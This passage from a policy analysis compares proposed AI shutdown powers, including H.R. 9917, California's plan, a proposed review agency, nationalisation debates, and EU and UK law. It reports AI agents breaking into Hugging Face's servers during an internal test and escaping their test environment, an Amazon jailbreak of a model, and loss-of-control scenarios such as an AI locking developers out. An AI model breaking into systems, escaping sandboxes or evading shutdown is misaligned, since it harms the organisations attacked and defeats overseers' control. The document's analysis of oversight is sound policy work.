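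### Would it have covered the cases behind it?

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the break-in at Hugging Face and to the June shutdown, for which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". The bill probably would not have helped in either case.

In June, Amazon's researchers got Fable to do what they asked. The model hid nothing from its developer and caused no known damage. A government lawyer could argue that Fable was pursuing an unintended goal, because Anthropic never intended it to help exploit software flaws. But by that reasoning, every successful jailbreak would count as a loss of control. Without that argument, the Secretary would have had no covered incident, and Lutnick would still have had to use export law.

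The Hugging Face case is closer. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents began their attack during an internal test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the bill concerns systems offered to outsiders, and OpenAI had not released the research model.

The lack of a release may be the smaller difficulty. OpenAI would presumably qualify as a covered company because of the models it sells, and the draft defines a covered system by its computing cost alone. The government could therefore argue that OpenAI must be able to shut down all its covered systems, including those it has not released. The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

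The exclusion for testing is harder to overcome. The government's best argument is that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI would reply that the agents were still working on a structured test, though in a way nobody wanted. Congress could settle the matter by adding that the exclusion ends when a model escapes its test environment. It should, because developers are likely to discover during testing that a model can escape, and the present wording might protect them then.

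The reporting deadline would also have been too late. A company would have 15 days to tell Homeland Security about an incident after learning of it. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, six days after it shut down the last saved version of the model. A separate bill introduced by Moran, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would shorten the deadline to seven days and send the reports to the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026).

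Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide when to use it. The switch would be useful if a developer wanted to stop a model and couldn't, but it would not have helped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI's staff could have stopped the tests and decided not to.

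Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul wanted a committee to study the subject first and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. The Senate never voted on the bill, so the episode is weak evidence of how many senators would support it.

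### California's proposal

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a kill-switch bill that would also have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and face clearer liability for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*, he called it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public". In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state.

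Newsom changed his mind after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. In September 2026 he asked state agencies for recommendations that included some of the measures he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He presented the results on 18 November.

Under the proposal, state officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. UA.News reports that the order would take effect immediately and that the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the immediate danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would investigate afterwards.

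Unlike H.R. 9917, these terms would let California's officials act on evidence of a threat before any incident occurred, and would bar them from leaving an order in force indefinitely. The requirement to use the least restrictive measure would also give a company a specific ground for challenging an order in court. If California had taken Fable offline in June under these terms, Anthropic could have pressed the state to explain why a new filter would not be enough.

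The power would apply when a company refuses to contain its own system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California would probably not have ordered anything in July, because OpenAI shut its models down once it understood what they had done. But state officials would have heard about the attack sooner. The agencies want companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and to report more kinds of incident. SB 53's reporting duty covers little beyond deaths, injuries and actual catastrophes, so companies may not have to report a break-in that hurt nobody.

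The agencies also want licensed auditors to test models throughout training and give state regulators their unredacted findings. Officials would then no longer have to rely entirely on what a developer chose to tell them. A member of METR's staff told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The state might assign the auditors so that they don't depend on the companies for work.

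Another recommendation concerns recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state could cap the development and use of such systems. A cap on development would restrict a company's internal work even if the company had no customers. None of the federal bills described so far clearly does this.

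None of this has legal force yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". Anthropic welcomed the report in general terms and singled out its recommendations on independent evaluation. A separate ballot initiative, summarised in the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*, would create a commission that could issue emergency orders and, in limited circumstances, delay an increase in a model's abilities.

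For now, California has to use ordinary law. In the week of the report, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for its agents' attacks. Such a lawsuit may make developers more careful, but it is too slow to stop a model that is already causing harm.

### An agency with deadlines

Rasser's starting point is that no trusted body could have checked Amazon's claims in June. He wants Congress to create an independent agency to review frontier models and a separate emergency power to act on its findings. An agency without that power would leave officials looking for an old statute again, and officials could use the power based on unverified claims if Congress didn't also create the agency.

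Developers would submit each frontier model for a 30-day review before release. If someone later reported an acute danger, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim before a temporary order could be issued. It would then need independent confirmation and a written decision within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof throughout, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline.

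Rasser proposes remedies that become stricter as the danger grows. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and some monitoring. If a model could give moderate help to criminals, the developer might have to limit access and keep better records. A model with a highly dangerous ability and safeguards that people can bypass would justify temporary restrictions, and an acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

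Rasser thinks this scale would have given the government better options in June, and it would have. The two sides would still have disagreed about where Fable belonged on it, since Anthropic saw a narrow jailbreak and David Sacks saw a dangerous ability behind weak safeguards. The benefit would have come from requiring an agency to choose between these views and explain its choice in writing within about a month.

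Sceptics doubt that anyone can assess a model in 72 hours when developers spend months testing their own. Rasser answers that the agency would only check one specific claim against the results of its earlier review. This is convincing for a jailbreak, which experts can try to repeat, but less so for a model like OpenAI's research model, which the agency might never have reviewed because OpenAI didn't intend to release it.

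On the night of the June order, Anthropic suggested that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. The suggestion deserves some credit because the company would be subject to that power itself, although clear rules would also have protected it from the kind of letter it had just received. A power over releases would not cover models that a company uses only internally.

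The table applies the four proposals to the three cases discussed so far.

| Proposal | Fable's jailbreak in June | The Hugging Face break-in | The Ohio training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably no order, for lack of a covered incident | Doubtful, because the attack began in a structured test | No order, because the company has no customers |
| California's proposal | An order only with compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or loss of control | An order if OpenAI had refused to contain its agents | An order only if California has authority over the company |
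| Rasser's agency | A patch or temporary limits after a 72-hour review | Perhaps an emergency review, without earlier results to rely on | Probably nothing, because the company plans no release |
| Anthropic's suggestion | Too late, unless officials had blocked the launch | Nothing, because the research model was not for release | Nothing, for the same reason |

### Abuse, attackers and China

An official with the power to shut down a dangerous AI model might also use it against a political opponent's model. Stan wrote in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (2026) that the catch in H.R. 9917 is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. A federal judge has found that this administration punished Anthropic for its speech. The bill's loose definition of loss of control would make abuse easier, because an official looking for a pretext could probably find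 some unintended behaviour in any company's agents.

Supporters can reply that officials already have enough power to abuse, with fewer rules to follow than H.R. 9917 would impose. Lutnick took two models offline without publishing any finding. Rasser makes a similar point about business rivals, arguing that in June the result depended on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". The bill would at least require the Secretary to identify an incident, report to Congress and defend the order in court.

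This reply would be stronger if the new power replaced the old ones. H.R. 9917 leaves export controls as they are, so an official who could not show a covered incident might send another export letter instead. Rasser's agency would be harder to misuse because its leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms and Congress would have to renew its mandate periodically. In California, elected politicians and their appointees would presumably control the power, and some might gain votes by confronting an unpopular company. A court could suspend their order, but only after the model had gone offline.

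Another worry is that an attacker could gain control of a shutdown mechanism and disable a model that hospitals and banks rely on. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that H.R. 9917 would not create a universal switch or give Homeland Security direct access to companies' servers. Each company would keep its own controls and carry out the order itself. Developers that host their models can already turn them off, as Anthropic did within hours, so the bill would add little for an attacker to exploit. A forged government order is a more realistic problem, and companies would need a quick way to verify orders.

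If the company keeps the controls and the model takes them over, an order to the developer would be useless, and someone would have to cut the power or disconnect the data centre. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, opens with a rogue AI that has locked its developers out by changing the passwords on its own servers, but dismisses such scenarios as science fiction.

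Senator Paul's question about prescriptions raises a more ordinary problem. A small medical software company would not meet the bill's revenue test, but it might build its product on a large model from a company that does. An order against that model would then take the product down too. The bill requires the Secretary to consider fallback systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but this helps only if customers have another system to use.

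Opponents also argue that shutdowns would help China. Rasser accepts that Chinese models are cheaper and nearly as good, and argues that this is a reason for clear rules. The June order cut off customers worldwide without warning, which gave them a reason to consider Chinese suppliers. A scheduled review takes a known amount of time, and much of it could overlap with testing that developers already do. H.R. 9917 would burden companies even less in normal times, because they would mainly have to maintain a mechanism that most already have.

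This answers the objection for reviews and short interruptions. It is a much weaker answer if the government stops a leading developer's training for a year, because Chinese rivals could use that year to catch up no matter how fair the procedure was. H.R. 9917 also couldn't reach copies of a Chinese open model that people run on their own machines, so the government would have more power over American hosted models than over some of their Chinese competitors.

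### Federal law and state orders

If California ordered a company to halt a model while Homeland Security let it run, the company would have to obey California. A federal official's decision not to act doesn't normally cancel a state order, and the draft of H.R. 9917 has no clause that would displace one. The case would be harder if the Pentagon had used the Defense Production Act to order the company to keep supplying the model. Valid federal law prevails over state law, so the company would probably have to keep running the model for the Pentagon even if it shut it down for everyone else.

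Congress can also pre-empt state laws, which means replacing them or preventing states from passing them. The dispute over pre-emption centres on the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. It would make the largest developers publish their plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors want a single national standard to avoid a patchwork of state regulations.

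The bill grew out of a June draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but let them regulate how people use the models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) noted that critics consider development the most important part for safety. Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

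As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The list does not mention emergency shutdowns, so California might be able to create its shutdown power but not require the new audits and reports that officials would need to decide when to use it.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, so states could keep stricter laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not yet released the full text. Obernolte has not agreed to the change, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Lieu also wants a federal minimum and says he would reject a bill that limits states to the federal standard.

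The trade group in the Broadband Breakfast report argues that one national rulebook would be cheaper, and estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The stronger argument for a single authority is that a company whose AI agents are attacking someone shouldn't have to work out which of several conflicting orders to obey. But Congress could solve that by specifying which orders take precedence, while still letting states require audits.

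### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. Senator Ed Markey promised a large number of subpoenas. A bipartisan group of more than two dozen House members, co-led by Moran, also plans to look into the causes of AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond.

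No shutdown bill has passed either house. H.R. 9917 is still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January, when unfinished bills lapse. If it lapses, he would be well placed to try again, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post. The FRONTIER Act went to a different committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte still hoped for a hearing on it in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December.

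Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes, and he has dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy". Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Sending him a bill would normally take 60 Senate votes, four more than Democrats have. A shutdown bill is more likely than most to attract Republicans, since two of them, Moran and Kennedy, have each sponsored one.

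Democrats may also hesitate, because H.R. 9917 would give the power to a Homeland Security Secretary who answers to Trump. Lieu is evidently willing to accept that, since he wants the bill passed while Trump is in office. Colleagues who worry more about abuse could insist on an independent agency like the one Rasser proposes, but it would take longer to set up, and Trump would have less reason to sign a bill creating it.

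## Taking control of a project instead of stopping it

Officials who learn that a model can break into almost any computer network may want to use it, although the sponsors of the shutdown bills assume that a government would want a dangerous model switched off. If officials closed the project, their own country would lose the model too, and a rival might build an equivalent a few months later. Taking over the project would let them keep the model while denying it to others.

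### Two predictions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about machines far more intelligent than people, that such a machine would matter enormously to a country's security. He expected that once respected scientists thought one was near, intelligence agencies would start watching the people who might build it. If a project on the state's territory then made enough progress, the government could take it over.

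Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, quotes Bostrom as writing that such a project could be "promptly nationalized". Carrigan calls this politically naive, partly because Bostrom seemed to assume that technology companies were not already involved in national security. The criticism is fair because a government that already has a contract with a company has less need to seize it.

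Bostrom wasn't sure that a government would act promptly. He warned that intelligence agencies might miss the breakthrough, and that politicians might ignore their warnings even if the agencies noticed it. He also thought that leaders who took the risk seriously might outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas. That would shut down companies' work in those areas, but the state could still let its own laboratory continue.

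Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the idea into a dated forecast in 2024. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, he predicted some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He gave five reasons:

- Superintelligence would decide wars, so that even a lead of a few months could matter.
- Private companies could not keep Chinese spies from stealing it.
- No chief executive should command something that powerful.
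- Companies racing each other would neglect safety.
- Only a government could organise allies and stop hostile countries from building their own.

He expected officials to do very little until a frightening demonstration, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the laboratories, changed their minds within weeks. He compared this to March 2020, when the United States went from ignoring Covid to closing most of the country.

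Aschenbrenner thought the danger of theft by itself required a government project. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that companies may be unable to keep determined states from stealing model weights without the government's help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese agents have "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. But the risk of theft is an argument for guards, vetting and secure buildings, which officials could demand without running the research. Of Aschenbrenner's reasons, only the one about command clearly requires the government to make the project's decisions.

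*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts that superintelligence is near and that armies will need it, but doubts that a government takeover will follow. The American military needs fighter aircraft, for example, and private companies build them. Aschenbrenner similarly thought the laboratories would merge more or less "voluntarily" and that the result might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

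By December 2026, part of his forecast looked accurate. Mythos had alarmed Washington, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. But the labs had not merged, and the September accord left them to monitor themselves.

### Full and soft nationalisation

In full nationalisation, the state takes ownership of a company or its most important assets, including the model weights and computers. In soft nationalisation, the company keeps its owners, but officials use contracts, regulation or pressure to control what it does.

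Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes how the government already controls the companies that make its weapons. It rarely owns shares in them, but it is their main customer, decides which employees get security clearances, restricts what they may tell foreigners, and places its own inspectors in their factories.

The table shows what would happen to a company's strongest model under each approach, assuming that everyone obeys.

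| | Shutdown | Soft nationalisation | Full nationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stay with the company, unused | Stay with the company; the state gets access and limits who else does | Belong to the state |
| Staff | Do other work or leave | Keep their employer, but may need clearances | Work for the state or a contractor, or leave |
| Misuse by outsiders | Ends while the model is off | Falls if officials restrict access | Falls if officials restrict access |
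| Theft | Still possible | Harder if the state helps with security | Harder if the state's security is good |
| Loss of control | Ends if the order covers training and internal use | Still possible | Still possible |
| Misuse by the state | Hardly possible | More likely | Most likely |

A takeover does not by itself reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system. A model that tends to escape from its sandbox will still tend to do so after the Pentagon takes over the project.

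The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that American officials would increase their control in stages. They would first demand information about models and large computing clusters, then require permission for certain training runs and releases. After that, they would bring the laboratories into classified work and direct some of the laboratories' computing power. They would consider formal seizure only if these steps failed or a crisis occurred.

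The real order in 2026 was messier, because Claude was running in the military's classified systems before officials had any say over when Anthropic released a model. By the summer, the government had some of each kind of control, but no statute set out how they fitted together.

### The atomic monopoly

People who predict that a government would take over an AI project usually have nuclear weapons in mind. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, to a new civilian commission. The commission owned all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that make a bomb explode) and nearly all the plants that produced it. Nobody could hold a patent on an invention useful only for atomic weapons. Anyone who passed on secret nuclear data with intent to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

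Contractors still did much of the work. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The government kept control of the dangerous material and the decisions. Aschenbrenner notes that private companies still make parts of nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so the AI project he expects would be unusually private by comparison.

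The comparison with AI is weakest on ownership. The government had paid for the Manhattan Project, so in 1946 it was mostly monopolising things it already had. There were no shareholders to buy out and no customers to cut off. Private investors paid for today's leading models, and the government would probably have to compensate them for seizing the weights.

Nuclear weapons and AI are also very different technologies. Producing plutonium takes reactors and large chemical plants, but anyone who gets hold of a model's weights can copy them. Atomic bombs had little civilian use, whereas millions of people use AI models at work. Jensen Huang of Nvidia makes a similar point about chips, which hospitals and video gamers use. He worries that the nuclear analogy will push governments towards weapons-style controls, and The Cairo Review endorses that concern.

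The monopoly did not work very well either. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, helped by spies who had worked inside the Manhattan Project. State control had not kept them out, which weakens the case for a takeover meant mainly to prevent theft. The 1946 Act also ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the American bomb, and Britain went on to make its own. Aschenbrenner wants an AI project to copy the wartime agreement between the two countries, but Congress abandoned that kind of sharing within a year of the war's end.

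### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

The Pentagon threatened to take control of an AI company's product in February 2026. On Tuesday 24 February, during the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday evening to let the military use Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), he said the Pentagon would otherwise declare the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the President make companies prioritise defence contracts.

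The reports rely on unnamed sources and differ on what the Pentagon would have used the Act to do. A senior defence official told Axios that the aim was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened to use the software even if the company didn't agree. AP's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech* reports much the same.

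The Pentagon could ignore the terms of a contract and go on using a copy of Claude that it already had. But to get a model with different safeguards, it would need Anthropic's engineers to do skilled work they objected to, and they could do it badly or resign. Anthropic might also have had a good case in court. A defence consultant suggested to Axios that the company could argue that the Act speeds up the supply of ordinary commercial products, while the Pentagon was asking for custom software.

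Anthropic called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because in one the Pentagon labelled the company a security risk and in the other it treated Claude as essential to national security. A defence official had told Axios before the meeting, "We need them and we need them now." The threats were contradictory as policy, since the Pentagon could hardly ban a product and insist on having it. But a government can reasonably believe both that a product is essential and that its supplier is unreliable, and this is the usual reason for taking a supplier over.

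In March, Hegseth chose to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but parts of the government kept using its models. The Cairo Review relays reports from early June that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and adds that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency. The NSA was relying on a supplier that its parent department, the Pentagon, had declared a risk. Days later, the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5.

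If those reports are accurate, they are the best evidence so far for Bostrom's prediction. Officials thought Mythos was dangerous, and also wanted it, because it could find flaws in other people's software.

### A public stake in the companies

On 5 June, a week before the Anthropic order, Trump told reporters that his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake. Buntz also cites a report that senior officials had held preliminary talks with companies about the government buying shares. The administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

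Days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. He argued that AI draws on the knowledge of all humanity and should therefore benefit everyone. Trump said his voters' economic views and those of Sanders "aren't that far apart". Both men were talking about who should benefit from AI's profits, not whether a model was safe.

A minority stake would not give officials custody of the weights or the right to decide on a release. It could also make them slower to order a shutdown, because that would reduce the value of the government's own shares. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, predicted that nobody abroad would trust an American AI company that Washington partly owned, just as Americans distrust the Chinese company Huawei. If he is right, a stake would drive away foreign customers whose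 payments help to fund new models.

### Talent, money and expertise

A government that takes over an AI project can quickly seize its files, but it can't make the researchers stay. Aschenbrenner expects the staff of a national project to accept strict vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. Some of the laboratories' foreign researchers would not get a security clearance, and other employees would refuse to work on weapons.

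This objection gets weaker as AI systems do more of the research themselves. Aschenbrenner thinks they will eventually replace most of the staff, in which case a late takeover would need few willing people. But he wants the government to move early, when it would still need nearly all the staff, so that it has a couple of years to secure the laboratories before the most dangerous period.

Money is a problem too. Sam Altman predicted that governments would commit more resources than any private company once they got serious about superhuman AI, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. They could, but Aschenbrenner expects the cost to run into trillions of dollars, and Congress would have to approve it. Officials have a strong reason to prefer soft nationalisation, because it leaves most of that cost with private investors.

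The government's lack of expertise is harder to fix, and CAISI is too small to make up for it. Aschenbrenner himself expects officials to be late and clumsy, and points out that the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his work on the chain reaction. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that some parts of the government, such as the NSA, are much better with computers than the rest. But those agencies are good at breaking into systems and protecting them, which is different from training a frontier model safely. A national project would have to get that knowledge from the companies' researchers.

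### One office with all the power

Aschenbrenner argues that a government project would make a seizure of power less likely. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government, while a President would face courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders, restraints that have worked for a long time.

The checks on a President depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. Bostrom warns that advanced AI could automate policing, intelligence analysis and much of what armies do, which could make a coup easier. A President who controlled such systems would need the cooperation of fewer generals. Congress may also be a weak check. Only a handful of its members knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became President.

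*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* notes that having fewer owners reduces the number of people who might misuse the technology but lets a single bad leader do more with it. It also warns that such a leader might be impossible to remove. Which risk is larger depends on who is in office and what can restrain them. Judge Lin's ruling on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a reason not to assume that a national project would always be run carefully.

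Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress give a board of technical experts the authority to reject the training of a new model. This would help if the President respected it. In his 2025 paper, Bostrom argues against nationalisation altogether. He would let people and governments around the world buy shares in AI companies, so that powerful investors would have a reason to defend the companies' independence. Some of the data centres would be abroad, where American officials couldn't seize them.

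Bostrom's proposal would make an AI company hard for the host government to take over, but the government could still ban unsafe products and halt the development of more advanced models. The data centres abroad would make both a takeover and a halt harder, as in the example of the site in Quebec.

### When officials would stop a project and when they would take it

The Cairo Review lists four things that could push Washington towards much tighter control: a model with a clearly dangerous ability, a major advance that officials hear about too late, military dependence on AI, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. Either of the first two could lead officials to stop a project or to take it over, but military dependence and a Chinese breakthrough are reasons to keep the work going.

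Whether officials take over a project or stop it depends largely on whom or what they fear. If they fear foreign spies or criminals, they can restrict access and keep the model for their own use. If they fear that the company will refuse to serve the army, a shutdown would also deny the army the model. Stopping makes most sense when they fear the model itself, because they gain little by owning a model they can't control. In the Ohio example, officials who seized the company would still have to halt the training run.

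Officials might not halt a dangerous AI project if they believed China was close behind. Bostrom thinks a company could fend off a shutdown by pointing to Chinese competition. The same argument would not protect the company from a government takeover, and might encourage one, because officials would be even more eager to have the model.

Officials can also stop a project first and take more control later, since a letter is much quicker to prepare than a takeover. The June order partly followed this pattern. Officials gained no ownership of Anthropic, but the company's promises about its future models gave them more influence over it than they had before the shutdown.

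A government that takes over a project because it is dangerous may find the project very hard to stop. It will have spent a great deal of public money, and no regulator will have authority over it. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the leaders of any national project to remain willing to abandon the race if they find that they can't build the technology safely. The Manhattan Project's scientists began their work because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany was not close, the physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and they finished the bomb after Germany had surrendered.

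## How the answer differs in the EU, the United Kingdom and China

American officials could act against Anthropic and OpenAI because both are American. Mistral is French, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and DeepSeek is in Hangzhou. Different officials could stop those companies and would need to give different reasons.

### The European Commission

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had a written power to take an AI model off the market, which Congress has not given anyone in Washington. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It sets stricter rules for models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the abilities that create such a risk.

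Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A company that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros could pay up to 600 million.

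Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats withdrawal as the most extreme of these measures, yet the AI Act sets a stricter condition for a milder one. The Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern". For a recall, the Act requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. A company would argue in court that a recall needs at least as much evidence as an order to reduce risk.

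The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, can first hold a structured dialogue with the company, and the Commission can make any promises the company offers legally binding. Lutnick similarly tied the end of the June order to Anthropic's commitments, but he did it by letter and had no published procedure to follow. The Act gives a company at least ten working days to reply before the Commission acts, unless the matter is urgent.

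There is no public case of the Commission recalling a model, which is unsurprising after four months. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its formal powers only if these don't resolve its concerns.

The power also covers only models on the European market, and the Act exempts research and testing that a developer does before putting a model on sale. If the Ohio company moved its training run to Lille, the Commission would have little basis for stopping it. If the Commission recalled an American model, Europeans would lose access to it, but the developer could keep using it in the United States and training its successor.

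### Why Brussels can't invoke national security

The Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The AI Act accordingly does not affect member states' national security powers, and it exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

The Commission can still act on some of the same dangers. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public security, so a model that helps criminals break into power stations could qualify. But the Commission can't recall a model on the grounds that France's intelligence service considers a recall necessary for national security, and France can't use the Commission's power under Article 93. If the intelligence service learned that a Mistral model had escaped from its sandbox, it could tell the AI Office or ask the French government to use French law. No single body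 could weigh the intelligence against the company's technical records and then choose between a recall and a national security order.

France has shown how far a member state may go on its own. During deadly riots in New Caledonia, a French Pacific territory outside the EU, the government blocked TikTok for two weeks in May 2024. The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, refused to suspend the block while it was in force. In April 2025 it ruled the block unlawful because the government had imposed it for an indefinite period without trying milder measures first. As with the June order, service had resumed long before a court ruled against the government.

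A national regulator was also the first in Europe to halt a major AI service. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. The authority issued a similar order against DeepSeek in January 2025. Both orders concerned privacy, so they show that a European regulator can get a chatbot switched off quickly, but not that it would do so because a model was dangerous.

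### Two British laws

Ministers in the United Kingdom can act on national security directly, without the EU's division of powers between the union and its members. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets them block or undo a deal that gives someone control of a sensitive company or asset, including software and technical knowledge. AI is one of 17 sectors in which buyers must notify the government of certain deals in advance.

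Ministers have used the Act on technology close to AI. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company because it might have military uses. But the Act applies only when someone is acquiring something. It could keep a foreign buyer from taking over a British laboratory or licensing its model, but it gives ministers no power to stop the laboratory's own training run.

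The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is much broader. In an emergency, the government can make regulations with nearly the force of an Act of Parliament. These can prohibit activities and let officials requisition or destroy property, so a minister could have a data centre in Slough switched off even if its owner had no foreign customers or investors. No other legal power in these countries comes as close to solving the Ohio problem.

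The government would have to show that an emergency had begun or was about to begin, that it needed to act urgently, and that existing laws might be too slow or too weak. The Act's security ground covers only war and terrorism. If a model escaped on its own, ministers would rely on the ground of serious damage to human welfare, such as the loss of electricity or communications. Worrying test results would probably not be enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. No government has used this power, even during the Covid pandemic, when Parliament passed a separate law.

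### The cyber bill and the proposed kill switch

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services, would give ministers a more specific power. Part 4 would let the Secretary of State give directions in the interests of national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). These could require organisations to isolate high-risk systems that support essential services, according to *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations* by ADS, a defence and aerospace trade body.

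A minister could presumably direct a water company to disconnect an AI agent that was interfering with its pumps. The Bill also covers data centres, so a government lawyer might argue that a minister could make a data centre isolate a customer's model. It would be harder to use such a direction to stop a developer from training models in general.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed giving the Secretary of State a direct power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency (*"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, 2026). His co-sponsors included Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, data centres would hold regular drills, and the High Court could cancel the measures or order compensation.

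Sobel's definition of an emergency would leave gaps. It requires that an AI system has already contributed to a breach or failure in an important network and that the risk is catastrophic. The system must also be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. Like the American AI Kill Switch Act, the amendment would therefore be hard to use against a research model with no customers.

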